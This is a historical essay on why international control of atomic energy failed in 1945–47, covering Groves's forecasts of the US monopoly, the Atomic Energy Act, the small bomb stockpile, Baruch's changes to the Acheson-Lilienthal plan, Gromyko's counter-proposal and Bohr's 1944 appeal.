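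The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 3 million in mid-1946 and 1.6 million in mid-1947. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but it kept a much larger army within reach of western Europe. American troops could not have stopped that army, and Congress was not going to pay for a force that could. The bomb seemed to compensate for this weakness, because Stalin might hesitate to advance if he expected to lose Soviet cities. In May 1946 Time reported that American officials and much of the world believed this.

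Verification could not answer this argument. Even if both countries had given up atomic weapons and neither had cheated, the United States would have lost its counterweight to the Soviet army. To an American general, then, such a ban looked like a one-sided concession unless Moscow also cut its conventional forces, which the American plans did not require.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's planners nevertheless saw a long-term American interest in international control. Early in 1946, their *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* pointed out that atomic weapons work best against countries with centralised industries, such as the United States. It predicted that American pre-eminence would wane, and said Washington should therefore take "all possible action" before others had the bomb. But it also advised that progress "should not be hurried" and opposed disclosing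 any specialised technology until satisfactory safeguards were in place. The planners thought inspection could never be wholly effective in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee."

Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, gave Baruch more definite terms in the summer of 1946. Leahy wanted the UN to outlaw the use of atomic bombs, except in retaliation that a majority of the Security Council had approved. He advised against any treaty that limited American production until inspectors had tested their methods and found them effective, and until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. The peace treaty with Japan took effect in 1952, and Germany had no final settlement until the 1990s. Taken literally, Leahy's terms would have postponed any limit for more than forty years, though he could not have foreseen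 this and would probably have relented.

On 22 August 1946 Baruch's team met the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee, which was supposed to advise the Security Council on the use of force. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs. Baruch had told the UN only that existing bombs would be disposed of late in the process, under the terms of a treaty. Turner thought that the public believed the United States had made a definite commitment, and that this belief might be dangerous.

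The officers and Baruch's advisers then discussed other options for the bombs. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust and supply it to a UN force when the Security Council called for it. Baruch's adviser Ferdinand Eberstadt doubted that other countries would accept this, and preferred either having no bombs at all or giving them to the UN force itself. General Cabell suggested distributing bomb parts among several powers so that none could use them alone, but others objected that the bombs would then take too long to assemble in an emergency. General Lemnitzer worried that a country that secretly built a few bombs would gain more from them if even the UN had none. Eberstadt finally suggested that the United States hold the bombs first, then a UN force, and that they be destroyed at the end.

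Two months after Baruch's speech, his team had not decided whether the plan would end with no bombs in the world. John Hancock, another of Baruch's advisers, admitted that their thinking on this "had not completely jelled". He leaned towards having none, and he reminded the officers that Washington could not expect to decide alone when to get rid of the bombs. The notes contain no sign of a plot to keep the weapons, but a Soviet official who read them would have found little reason to believe that the United States would disarm.

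General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, estimated at the same meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. He also wanted the United States to negotiate so patiently and openly that it would have the support of the world, and especially of American scientists, if the Russians refused.

Groves had little faith in inspection. In November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that it could work only if the United States was ready to attack immediately any country that shut the inspectors out. He did not believe Americans would ever agree to fight because an inspector had been kept out of a city on the excuse of bad roads or smallpox. If other countries had atomic power stations, he would want his own inspector in every plant and a second man to make sure the inspector was still loyal to him. In August 1946 he added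 that it would not be hard to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside a large American factory, though the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had thought an effort on that scale should be impossible to hide. Still, he had told the senators that he did not oppose inspection, and he had agreed that it would make a surprise attack considerably less likely.

### Public opinion and the Canadian spy case

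In late August 1945, Gallup asked Americans whether the UN Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs or the United States should keep it to itself. More than 70 per cent wanted to keep it, and about one in seven chose the UN.

Those numbers are weaker evidence against international control than they look, because the question was about giving away a secret and did not mention inspection or a promise by other countries not to build bombs. People who opposed giving away the secret might have accepted a plan with those protections, particularly if Truman and senior Republicans had both recommended it.

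By the summer of 1946, officials were worried about public opinion for opposite reasons. Wallace, in a letter of 23 July reproduced by History Matters (1946), warned Truman of a growing feeling that another war was coming and that the only way to prevent it was "to arm ourselves to the teeth." A month later, Hancock feared that pressure would build against the use and continued manufacture of atomic bombs, and asked whether the government should try to prevent it. Groves thought a public debate unwise but favoured doing whatever was possible in private. Both Wallace and Hancock may have been partly right, since many Americans could have feared the Soviet Union and the bomb at the same time.

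The Gouzenko spy case strengthened the first fear. The case became public in February 1946, when an American radio commentator broke the story and Canadian police began arresting suspects. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the atomic project and had given Soviet agents samples of uranium.

Many in Washington concluded from the news that the country needed to guard its secrets more closely, and Congress was then writing the law on atomic energy. Logically, the news should instead have made people doubt how long the monopoly could last, because the Soviet Union plainly had some of the secret already.

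### Congress and the Atomic Energy Act

Some members of Congress had opposed sharing from the start. In September 1945 Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, home to Oak Ridge, wrote to Truman that it would be "unwise, impolitic and dangerous" to give the formula to Russia or anyone else (McKellar, 1945, *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman*). He included England and Canada, although British and Canadian scientists had helped to build the bomb.

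Truman wanted a law that would leave room for a treaty. In February 1946 he asked Senator Brien McMahon, who was sponsoring the main bill, to make sure the new American commission could carry out "at once" any international agreement on inspection or the production of fissile material (Truman, 1946). McMahon's first draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information. After the spy scandal, his committee rewrote it as a section on the "control" of information and gave the armed forces a formal channel to the commission.

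Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, six weeks after Gromyko's reply to Baruch. The act put fissile material and the plants that made it under government ownership and the civilian commission's control. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with any other country, even Britain, until it declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed.

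The Act left room for a deal, although it is often cited as proof that Congress had ruled one out. A later treaty approved by the Senate would override any conflicting part of the Act, which gave Truman much of the flexibility he had asked for. The main obstacle was getting the Senate to approve such a treaty.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, which meant 64 with all 96 present. No treaty could have been ready before the elections of November 1946, which left the Democrats with 45 seats, so Truman would have needed at least 19 Republicans. In practice he would have needed Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy. When Vandenberg saw the UN resolution that set up the UNAEC, he insisted on a clarification, and Byrnes assured him that control would come in stages, each of which would preserve the security of the countries taking part. Baruch told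 the August meeting that both Vandenberg and Tom Connally, the senior Democrat on foreign policy, had been "most emphatic" about stages.

The Senate was no longer isolationist. It had approved the UN Charter in July 1945 with only two votes against. On 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, it agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court, but Connally added a reservation that let the United States decide for itself which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the court's jurisdiction. Senators might have treated an atomic treaty the same way, approving it but reserving the right to judge whether each stage was complete. They would have rejected a treaty that required the United States to disarm first, as Moscow wanted.

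### How long would the monopoly last?

How much the United States would lose by giving up the bomb depended on how long it could expect to be the only country that had it. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and his deputy James Conant advised Stimson that any country with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. They used this estimate to argue for international control, since such a short lead was not worth much.

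Groves thought the lead would be far longer. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces his estimate from about ten years in September 1945 to between five and twenty in October. On 29 November Groves told the Senate committee that a country working in complete secrecy would need fifteen to twenty years, "more likely the latter". With a great deal of American, British and Swiss help, it might take five to seven. When McMahon asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves agreed that it was a guess, though a better informed one than anybody else's, and suggested that the true figure might be forty or fifty years. He also said that, as far as he knew, no other country was yet making a determined effort, but Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme three months earlier.

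| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When another country would have the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, without outside help |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
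| Actual Soviet test | | August 1949 |

Bush and Conant look slightly too pessimistic in the table because they were counting from 1944. If the count starts with Stalin's order of August 1945, the Soviet Union took almost exactly four years, and Bush and Conant's estimate was right. Gordin warns that many forecasters never said what they were counting from or to, and that "five years" stayed the popular answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

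Groves could not publicly give one reason for his confidence. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American agency that bought up uranium abroad. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he wanted it to control the world market in the ore. On 3 December 1945, four days after his Senate testimony, Groves (1945) reported that the countries in the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the uranium then being produced.

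Groves's figure of 97 per cent covered only countries that were already producing uranium, so Gordin makes the monopoly sound stronger than it was when he describes this as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Groves reckoned that the Trust countries had 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might come into use in ten years or more, and that Russia and Argentina had the rest. He wrote that Russia's ore was far inferior and that Moscow probably could not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." Stalin's instructions to Kurchatov show that he did disregard those costs.

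So Groves had identified the assumption on which his forecast depended, but did not believe that anyone would break it. Gordin argues that he was right about the obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the programme more than the physics did. But he underestimated how much a dictator could extract from a ruined economy. He also knew more than most people about Soviet espionage but seems to have left it out of his estimate. According to War on the Rocks, he was still telling the public in June 1948 that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints in 1945.

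The Joint Chiefs' planners consulted Groves for their paper on the UNAEC and repeated his guess of five to seven years with foreign help and fifteen to twenty without it. A reader who saw both documents might have taken them for two independent estimates that agreed. The long forecast also explains how the planners could recommend acting before other countries had the bomb and, in the same paper, advise against hurrying, since fifteen years left time for both.

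The error made a deal look like a much larger sacrifice than it was, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the two governments had signed a treaty at the start of 1947 and that the stages had taken Groves's minimum of five years. The United States would have given up its last bombs at the start of 1952. An official who expected the monopoly to last until 1960 or 1965 would have thought that the treaty gave up eight to thirteen years of it. In fact the treaty would have given up none, because the monopoly was going to end without a treaty more than two years before the last bombs had to go.

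This large difference should have mattered most to people who regarded the bomb as a diplomatic asset, but it would not have won over everyone. Vandenberg thought in December 1945 that Russia might need only two years, and in April 1946 that the secret would not last more than five, yet he insisted on stages as firmly as anyone. For him a short monopoly was a reason to demand better safeguards. The generals would still have worried about the Soviet army after a correct forecast, since their worry did not depend on the Soviet Union lacking a bomb. A shorter forecast would have strengthened the advocates of a deal inside the American government, but it would not have made anyone there willing to disarm first.

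### Bikini and the stockpile

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch presented his plan, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A second test followed under water on 25 July. The armed forces had planned the tests since the winter to learn how ships would stand up to atomic attack, and Truman had postponed them from May, saying that members of Congress wished to attend. The timing was therefore not a deliberate answer to Gromyko, and Soviet observers were among the guests. But Truman could have postponed the tests again and did not. Ross lists support for testing among Truman's missteps. Wallace, in his letter of 23 July, named Bikini and the continued production of bombs among the actions that made other countries doubt American intentions. Truman dismissed him in September, after Wallace criticised his policy towards Moscow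 in public.

The tests used up two bombs from a very small supply. The government kept the size of the stockpile secret until 1993, when the Department of Energy (1993) published these figures:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, with 32 bombs in 1947 and 110 in 1948, but it also shows a small stockpile that grew quickly after the talks had stalled. Even the official figures may overstate how many bombs were ready for use. In early 1947 there were probably parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

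One can read these numbers as evidence of restraint. A government that meant to base its power on the bomb would surely have built more than eleven in two years, especially while it was demobilizing its army. On this reading, Truman kept the stockpile small because he disliked the bomb and hoped to be rid of it.

The other reading is that the United States built few bombs because it could not easily build more. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that he wanted to keep the plants running to have "a sufficient supply of bombs on hand" until the country settled its policy. But scientists were leaving Los Alamos for universities, and Department of Energy historians describe keeping staff as his most serious short-term problem. DuPont, which ran Hanford, was determined to withdraw, and Groves had to bring in General Electric. One of Hanford's three reactors was also out of use from March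 1946, because its graphite was swelling and the engineers wanted to save the reactor for an emergency.

The second reading better explains the low numbers of 1946 and 1947. Truman showed restraint only in that he did not order a crash effort to overcome these problems. New designs, tested in the spring of 1948, allowed more bombs and more powerful ones. By then, even a president who had honestly wanted control in 1946 would have had reason to build, so the jump in 1948 and 1949 does not prove that Truman had been insincere earlier.

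The small stockpile could not reassure Stalin, because Washington kept its size secret. In a 1949 speech McMahon, by then one of the best-placed senators on atomic matters, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of the speech, in which he complained that only the commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew. Publishing the number in 1946 would have shown Moscow that the United States was not racing to build an arsenal, but also that it had only nine bombs to hold back the Soviet army.

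## Did Baruch's changes to the plan make the difference?

Most of what the Soviet Union objected to in Baruch's plan was already in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Many accounts still put much of the blame for the failure on Baruch, who added punishments and a limit on the veto to a scheme that its designers had worded carefully to avoid offending Moscow. If these additions sank the talks, a small change could have saved them, since Truman could have picked someone else or told Baruch to present the report as it stood.

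### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman named Baruch on 18 March 1946, while Congress was still arguing over the domestic atomic bill and many members wanted to release as little information as possible. Baruch had advised presidents of both parties, and senators trusted him. Wu concludes that the administration hoped Baruch would give it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing after Baruch pledged in writing that the United States would not sign a treaty or disclose anything unless safeguards were in place, and would make no agreement that Congress had not approved.

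This fits better with Donovan's view that Truman wanted to win over the public and senior Republicans than with Craig and Radchenko's suspicion that he wanted international control to fail. But a popular negotiator would also have been useful to a president who expected to fail and wanted to avoid blame.

Baruch chose his own team. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope was a former newspaper editor. Lilienthal's consultants and Acheson's committee declined to stay on under Baruch, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. Hancock had opposed keeping the consultants anyway, because he thought scientists brought the rigidity of their own field into politics and negotiation.

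Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because he thought it reduced him to a "messenger boy". Early on, he suggested to Byrnes that the UNAEC talks might cover worldwide disarmament in all weapons. Byrnes called this a serious mistake, and a member of the Senate's atomic committee told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch, limited to atomic energy, compensated by demanding the strictest atomic agreement he could get.

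That is a guess about his motives, but the larger ambition did show in Baruch's speech of 14 June. He said that before a country gave up its "winning weapons", it needed a guarantee of safety against germ weapons, gas and even "against war itself". He did not repeat this among his formal conditions, but a suspicious Soviet official could still have concluded that the Americans would keep their bombs until nobody could start a war of any kind.

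Truman had approved both the penalties and the exemption from the veto before Baruch spoke. When a reporter asked six days after the speech whether Baruch had been under orders to use the Acheson report, Truman answered that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). So a different negotiator might still have presented the same plan, though Truman probably would not have thought of these changes himself.

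### What Baruch changed and what he kept

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 1946) | Gromyko proposal (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Authority owns or leases them and runs them | Authority has "dominion"; nations and companies may mine under its control, but it owns the uranium and thorium produced | Nations keep them |
| Plants that make fissile material | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns what they make | Nations keep them |
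| Inspection | Mainly of raw materials, and as part of licensing | The same, with a right of entry for the Authority's staff | Left to a committee to study |
| Punishment | Not mentioned | Penalties fixed in advance for five kinds of violation | National laws; a committee to study sanctions |
| Veto | Not mentioned | None over punishment | Kept |
| What happens first | A treaty, then a survey and control of raw materials | The same | A ban on atomic weapons |
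| When American bombs go | At some later stage, not specified | Once control and punishment are working; no date | Within three months of the ban taking effect |

The Department of Energy calls enforcement Baruch's one major change. That change mattered most in the New York negotiations, but Baruch also changed the terms for owning mines, which made the plan less demanding.

Searls doubted that an international body could manage all the world's uranium. Mining executives told Baruch the same, and one warned that an international administration would upset wages and be impossible to manage with staff of so many nationalities. Hancock added that some countries depended on mines where uranium was only a by-product. He favored more inspection over ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not resolve the question. Baruch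 chose the vague word "dominion", which let the form of control vary from one deposit to another.

Under Baruch's version a national uranium mine would no longer be a violation in itself, so inspectors would have to check licences and weigh ore. This weakened the plan's simplest way of detecting violations. It also offered Stalin little, because his programme needed uranium and the Authority would have taken the ore from any mine he kept.

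Baruch asked for "adequate ingress and egress" for the Authority's staff to carry out inspections, and the Soviets made this a main target of their attacks. He was not the first to raise the issue. Conant and Groves had already complained to the consultants that their draft played down inspection too much, and Conant considered freedom of access vital.

Baruch did little to settle when the United States would give up its atomic bombs. He did not define any stages for reducing the arsenal, although *The Manhattan Project* describes his plan as reducing it by carefully defined stages.

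### Punishment and the veto

Baruch promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences: illegally having or using a bomb, illegally having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He gave two main reasons. One was that the public would not believe in a treaty without enforcement. The other, he told the UNAEC, was that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he estimated the warning time at three months to a year. The physics of the Hanford reactors suggests that he was closer to the truth than the consultants, who counted on a year or more.

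Baruch concluded that a violator must not be able to block the Security Council. He stressed that he was asking for an exception to the veto only in the field of atomic energy. The American delegation later argued that this left the principle of the veto intact, since countries would freely accept the exception by signing the treaty.

When Baruch's team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, which had worked on the original scheme, both groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions to the plan. Baruch objected that without sanctions the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal granted this, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs, but only General Spaatz of the air force supported sanctions. Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that they would be effective or acceptable.

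Their objection is clearest if the violator is the Soviet Union. Seven votes in the Security Council would not have stopped a Soviet reactor. Other countries would have had to bomb it or invade, and if they were willing to do that, a Soviet veto would not have protected it. Baruch suggested that the UN could also punish individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. But the Allies could try German leaders at Nuremberg only because they had first occupied Germany.

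The consultants had assumed much the same outcome without putting it in their report. One of them imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who throws out the Authority's staff and starts work on a bomb. The other countries then go to war against him with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the plant first. Both versions of the plan therefore relied on the threat of war, and Baruch wanted that threat written into the treaty.

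The critics' reply is strong, but it does not cover the Council's power to order members to cut trade and communications. Without a veto, the Council could have bound every member to do so. This might have hurt a small country badly, but it would have done less to the Soviet Union, which produced most of what it needed at home.

A better argument for fixed penalties is that the United States might have hesitated to act. In his memorandum on a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April, Hancock doubted that the country would really attack a violator. Everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, he wrote, and nobody had prepared. He called this "the crux of the issue". A treaty that spelled out the penalty beforehand might have made it harder for Americans to ignore a violation, even though removing the veto would not have made them more willing to fight. Such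 a treaty might also have led other governments to expect the United States to act, and deterrence depends mostly on that expectation.

The United States had been one of the veto's firmest supporters a year earlier. While the UN Charter was being drafted, American experts looked for a way to let the Council override a single great power, but gave up because the administration would not let an outside body order American troops into action. Baruch was willing to accept that risk for atomic violations. The risk was small for the United States in 1946, because most of the Council was on its side, but it would have been much larger for the Soviet Union.

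Baruch could have gotten much of what he wanted through Article 51 of the Charter instead, which allows countries to defend themselves together against an armed attack without waiting for the Security Council. The third American memorandum to the UNAEC, dated 12 July, suggested that the treaty might broaden the definition of "armed attack" to include certain preparations for an atomic one. Other countries could then have claimed a legal right to act against a violator, whatever the Council did. Moscow would probably have disliked this too, since the same countries would have been acting against the same likely target, but it would not have looked like an assault on the Charter.

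Gromyko said in July that weakening the unanimity rule would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who took part in early arms-control negotiations and whose history Wu relies on, thought the Soviets read Baruch's demand as an American decision to attack the basis of the post-war settlement. He also thought the demand let them oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend a Charter that all the delegates had signed, which was much easier than explaining why the Soviet Union would not let foreigners see its factories.

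### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the plan's real fault was the order of its steps. In his letter to Truman of 23 July 1946, he compared the talks to a card game in which the Russians had two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic science had got, or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The Americans had a much stronger hand, with bombs, working plants, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Yet Washington was asking Moscow to show "her only two cards" at once, and would then decide whether to go on playing. Wallace wanted a single treaty that committed the United States to disclose its information and destroy its bombs at a set time, or after set actions by other countries.

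The letter became public in September, and Baruch protested to Truman that Wallace had misunderstood the plan. He argued that the treaty would set the stages, so the United States could not stop whenever it liked, and that no country would have to reveal its ore before the treaty was in force. Baruch and Wallace met on 27 September. By Baruch's account, Wallace conceded that he had not been fully informed but refused to sign a public correction.

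Baruch was right about the text. His June speech assigned the survey of raw materials to the Authority, which would not exist until countries had ratified the treaty. The speech also provided for the Authority's charter to fix the stages, or at least a method of moving from one to the next. The Americans would even have disclosed some technical information before anyone signed, because other delegations needed it to judge the proposals. In the covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee estimated that this information could save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five. But Soviet spies had already obtained better information, so Stalin would have gained little from it.

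Wallace was right that the United States would hold the advantage. The survey was to be one of the Authority's first tasks, but the plan set no date for disposing of American bombs. The UNAEC's December 1946 report proposed that the commission decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. Washington could not have halted the process alone under that rule, but it could have counted on most of the votes. If the process had stalled after the survey, the Americans would have known where the Soviet mines were and would still have had their bombs.

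However, the early survey was the consultants' idea, not Baruch's. They proposed it in their first draft, before they had written anything else about the transition, and in their finished report they called control of raw materials an essential prerequisite for all further progress. Wallace's criticism therefore applies just as well to the consultants' plan, which Baruch is supposed to have spoiled.

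### Why Washington could not accept the Gromyko proposal

Gromyko's proposal of 19 June consisted of two resolutions. The first contained a three-page draft treaty (United Nations, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, 1946). Besides the ban and the three-month deadline for destroying existing bombs, the treaty would have required countries to pass laws to punish violators. The second resolution would have set up two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one on ways to ensure that countries kept the treaty, including sanctions.

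Joseph Nogee, whose 1961 history Wu quotes, wrote that these proposals "really constituted no plan at all". The proposed ban was definite, but his criticism is fair when applied to control. The United States would have destroyed its bombs while a committee was still discussing how to check whether anyone else was making them. The Soviet side acknowledged during the talks that nobody could guarantee that a second agreement, on control, would follow the first.

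Leaving punishment to national law made this worse. National courts can deal with a smuggler or a rogue company, but the violator everyone had in mind was a government, and Soviet prosecutors were not going to charge their own leaders. After other delegates raised the point, Gromyko called it a misinterpretation. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from the end of July, he explained that the Security Council could act and if necessary impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, so it could have blocked sanctions against itself, which was the case that worried Washington. He also said that no inspection could guarantee peace, and that the only guarantee of control was co-operation among nations.

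Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported critics' objection that an earlier prohibition had left great stocks of weapons before and during the war, and that there was little reason to expect better from a ban on atomic weapons that rested on promises alone. Baruch had made a similar point in his speech, saying that nations had already tried "simple renunciation" and failed.

The proposal also protected the Soviet Union less than it appears to. Destroying a bomb does not destroy the fissile material inside it. The UNAEC discussed this problem in 1947. The Soviet delegate wanted the word "destruction" in the text, although he agreed that the nuclear fuel should be saved for peaceful use. The American delegate replied that the real issue was who would control the fuel, and the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. Under Gromyko's treaty the United States would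 have kept its fuel, its plants and the people who knew how to build bombs, with no foreign inspectors to check whether it was building them again. A Soviet government that was seriously afraid of American bombs should have wanted inspectors at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It did not ask for them in June, which suggests that it valued the ban mainly for its political effect, or expected Washington to refuse.

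### If the United States had offered the original report

If Truman had sent Acheson to the UNAEC in June 1946 to present the Acheson-Lilienthal Report without amendment, the Soviet objection to losing the veto over punishment would not have arisen, at least at first, because the report mentioned neither the veto nor punishment. Gromyko would have lost his best public argument. The December showdown might not have happened either, since Baruch had forced it. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", and a less confident negotiator might have let the talks continue.

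Not all of that was due to the June speech. Baruch offered his plan there as "a basis for beginning our discussion", and hardened his position afterwards. Fowler was wrong to blame him for ruling out any essential change from the start.

Without Baruch's changes, foreign control would still have been the largest Soviet objection. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. He was attacking the UNAEC's first report, which did not insist that the Authority own mines. The original plan required it to, and would also have put foreign managers in Soviet reactors and separation plants. On this point, the original plan would have been slightly worse for Moscow than the one it rejected.

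The dispute over timing would have remained too. Acheson's committee said in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when the Authority opened. The United States would have to stop "at some stage", and its government would choose when. Gromyko could have attacked that condition as easily as anything Baruch said.

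Even if Baruch had left punishment out of the plan, the question would probably have come up later. The consultants left it out of their report, but diplomats drafting a treaty would have had to say what happened after a violation, and senators would have asked. The question might have done less damage after months of work on technical matters. In the autumn of 1946 Molotov gave up any veto over the daily work of inspectors, so Moscow was able to compromise a little on the subject even while Baruch was pressing it. But a plan with no penalties would have had a harder time in the Senate, where members of the atomic committee seemed to welcome Baruch's terms when he briefed them two days before his speech.

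The talks after Baruch left are a partial test of whether his changes made the difference. He served only until 4 January 1947, according to a note to Truman's letter accepting his resignation. Wu overlooks this when she blames him for passing up a Soviet amendment of 1947 that would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote; it was his successors who passed it up. The talks went on without him for more than two years and came no closer to agreement on ownership, on searching for hidden plants, or on when the United States would give up its bombs. The test is imperfect because his terms were by then part of the UNAEC's adopted report, and to drop them his successors would have had to repudiate what ten friendly members had voted for.

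In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. Sobolev was only one official, and the account of the conversation is Lindsay's. But Sobolev was speaking privately, with no public to persuade, and he did not base his objection on the veto. If he described Soviet policy accurately, his government would have rejected Oppenheimer's version for the same reason as Baruch's.

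## Was there a better chance before 1946?

By the time Sobolev told Lindsay that Moscow wanted no outside control, the Soviet crash programme was fourteen months old and the wartime alliance had collapsed. Several people had wanted to approach Stalin earlier. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, asked Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone had built one. Henry Stimson asked Truman in September 1945 to make Stalin a direct offer. Vannevar Bush drew up a plan in November to build trust in stages. Byrnes proposed its first step in Moscow in December, and the Soviets agreed.

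### Bohr's appeal of 1944

Bohr had escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and was advising the British and Americans on the bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and afterwards wrote him a letter describing the project's progress and warning that the weapon would change relations between countries (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). In July he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, whom he met in August. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling it. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, he asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but he gave no details about inspection, raw materials or the future of the plants.

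Niels Bohr later explained in an open letter to the UN, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, why he had considered early consultation among the wartime allies urgent. He thought it might create the "atmosphere of mutual confidence" they would need for everything else.

Bohr's proposal had an advantage that no later one could match, because in 1944 nobody had a bomb and so nobody had to disarm first. The dispute over staging that blocked the 1946 talks did not yet exist, and the Soviet Union had only a small research project to give up. But the Americans were not going to stop work in the middle of a war, so talks could have dealt only with what would happen afterwards. Unless the talks moved very quickly, the United States would have bombed Hiroshima before they reached an agreement.

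Bohr never came close to persuading either leader. In September 1944 they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) recorded their answer in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, which uses the British code name for the project. They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, agreed that their two countries would keep working together after the war, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Their suspicion of Bohr was unfair, since he had turned down a Russian invitation, as Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, and Bush and Groves saw little danger that he would be indiscreet, according to the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*.

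Even if Roosevelt had wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb, he would have had to persuade Churchill or break his word to him. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Britain and the United States each promised not to give third parties any information about the bomb without the other's consent. Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly because he feared "the threat from the east".

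Bohr had more success with the officials. The Arms Control Association credits him with persuading Bush and Conant that an international authority would be safer than secrecy. At the end of September 1944 they proposed to Stimson a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Neither Stimson nor Bush ever passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

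### Would telling Stalin have made him less suspicious?

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr knew that Moscow had been aware of the project since 1942, so he can hardly have expected the news to surprise Stalin. The value of telling Stalin would have been to show that his allies were willing to share the information.

Stalin also knew that the Americans and British were hiding the bomb project from him. Their secrecy may have done less harm than one would expect, because even a friendly government might keep a new weapon secret in wartime, and Stalin kept plenty of secrets from his allies. An early, voluntary disclosure could have done more good than the secrecy did harm, because he would have learned more from it. A government that planned to threaten him with the bomb had little reason to mention it in advance and propose talks.

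This argument works only if Stalin would have taken the disclosure at face value. Beria had suspected a trap even in a stolen British report, and he and Stalin would probably have been no more trusting of something Churchill volunteered. They could have concluded that the British had caught a Soviet spy, or that the Allies wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into concessions over Poland.

Disclosure might also have started the Soviet crash programme earlier. Stalin had done little with his spies' reports before Hiroshima, and official word from the American president could have led him to give the orders of August 1945 some months sooner. The shortage of uranium would have reduced that gain, but confirming what he already knew would still have been risky.

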